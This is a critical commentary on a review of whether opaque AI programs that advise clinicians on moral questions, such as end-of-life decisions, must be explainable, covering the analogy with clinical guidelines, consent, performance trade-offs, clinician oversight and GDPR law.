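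The review compares opaque programs with clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without supporting evidence, yet doctors use them every day and are free to depart from them. A doctor could likewise treat an opaque program's advice as one consideration among many. The review prefers this comparison to the more common one with MRI scanners, because radiologists understand how those work.

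However, a recommendation can come with reasons even when it lacks trial evidence. A guideline on withdrawing ventilation can explain why the panel gave so much weight to the patient's earlier wishes, and a doctor who disagrees can respond to that explanation or write to the panel. She can't do this with a number such as 0.13, which comes without reasons. The comparison is therefore weaker for moral verdicts than for diagnoses, because on a moral question the panel's reasons are the main grounds for following its advice.

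The review points out that patients consent to treatment for illnesses with no known cause, and after diagnoses that doctors reached only by ruling out everything else. If patients can consent without knowing how their disease works, they don't need to know how a program works. This seems right, since consent requires Sal to know about the drug's effects, not about the links in a network.

The review then argues that a doctor who has other knowledge to draw on can explain her choice of treatment without the program's explanation of its recommendation, while a doctor who has none couldn't assess that explanation anyway. But the nurses of the 17-year-old who refused his HIV drugs fall between these two cases, because the ethicist's explanation drew on facts they already knew and still gave them something they lacked.

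Another argument concerns performance. Explainable algorithms are a subset of all possible algorithms, so the best explainable one can't outperform the best one overall. If *P*(*a*) is the performance of algorithm *a*, *E* is the set of explainable algorithms and *A* is the set of all algorithms, then

$$\max_{a\in E}P(a)\le\max_{a\in A}P(a)$$

This is true but has little bearing on real projects. Developers can't choose the best algorithm in existence, and with 69 training cases a large opaque network might well do worse than a small map. For moral verdicts, *P* would also usually measure agreement with ethicists, and a hospital might reasonably give up a little agreement to get advice that its staff can discuss.

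The review also relies on clinicians to supply the judgement that the program lacks. But it argues against expecting much from explanations by citing evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, and that evidence also weakens the case for clinicians as a safeguard. If a tired doctor nearly always follows the score, a human has technically made the decision, but the patient is hardly better protected than if the program had decided alone.

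The review's account of the law is partly out of date. Its search ended in May 2024, when critics could still say that the GDPR mentioned a right to explanation only in its non-binding preamble. The Court of Justice has since found the right in Article 15. But the ruling concerns automated decisions, so it is compatible with the review's main conclusion.

Freyer and colleagues found similar disagreement in the ethical literature. Of the 44 papers they analysed, 27 argued against a general requirement of explainability and 17 argued for one. Ten of the 27 held that the need for explainability depends on the context. Many opponents would still require developers to disclose a system's risks, data and test results, so the disagreement is often about how much to explain. Most of the papers discuss medical AI in general rather than moral advice.

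Some papers hold that more morally significant decisions need more justification, which would make verdicts on whether to let a patient die among those that need the most. Others argue that a lack of alternatives can excuse a lack of explanation, for instance where specialists are scarce. A rural hospital without an ethicist could use the second argument to defend an opaque program. But it would first have to show that the program gives better advice than its own staff would with a page of written guidance, and its doctors would still owe the patient a reason for what they did.
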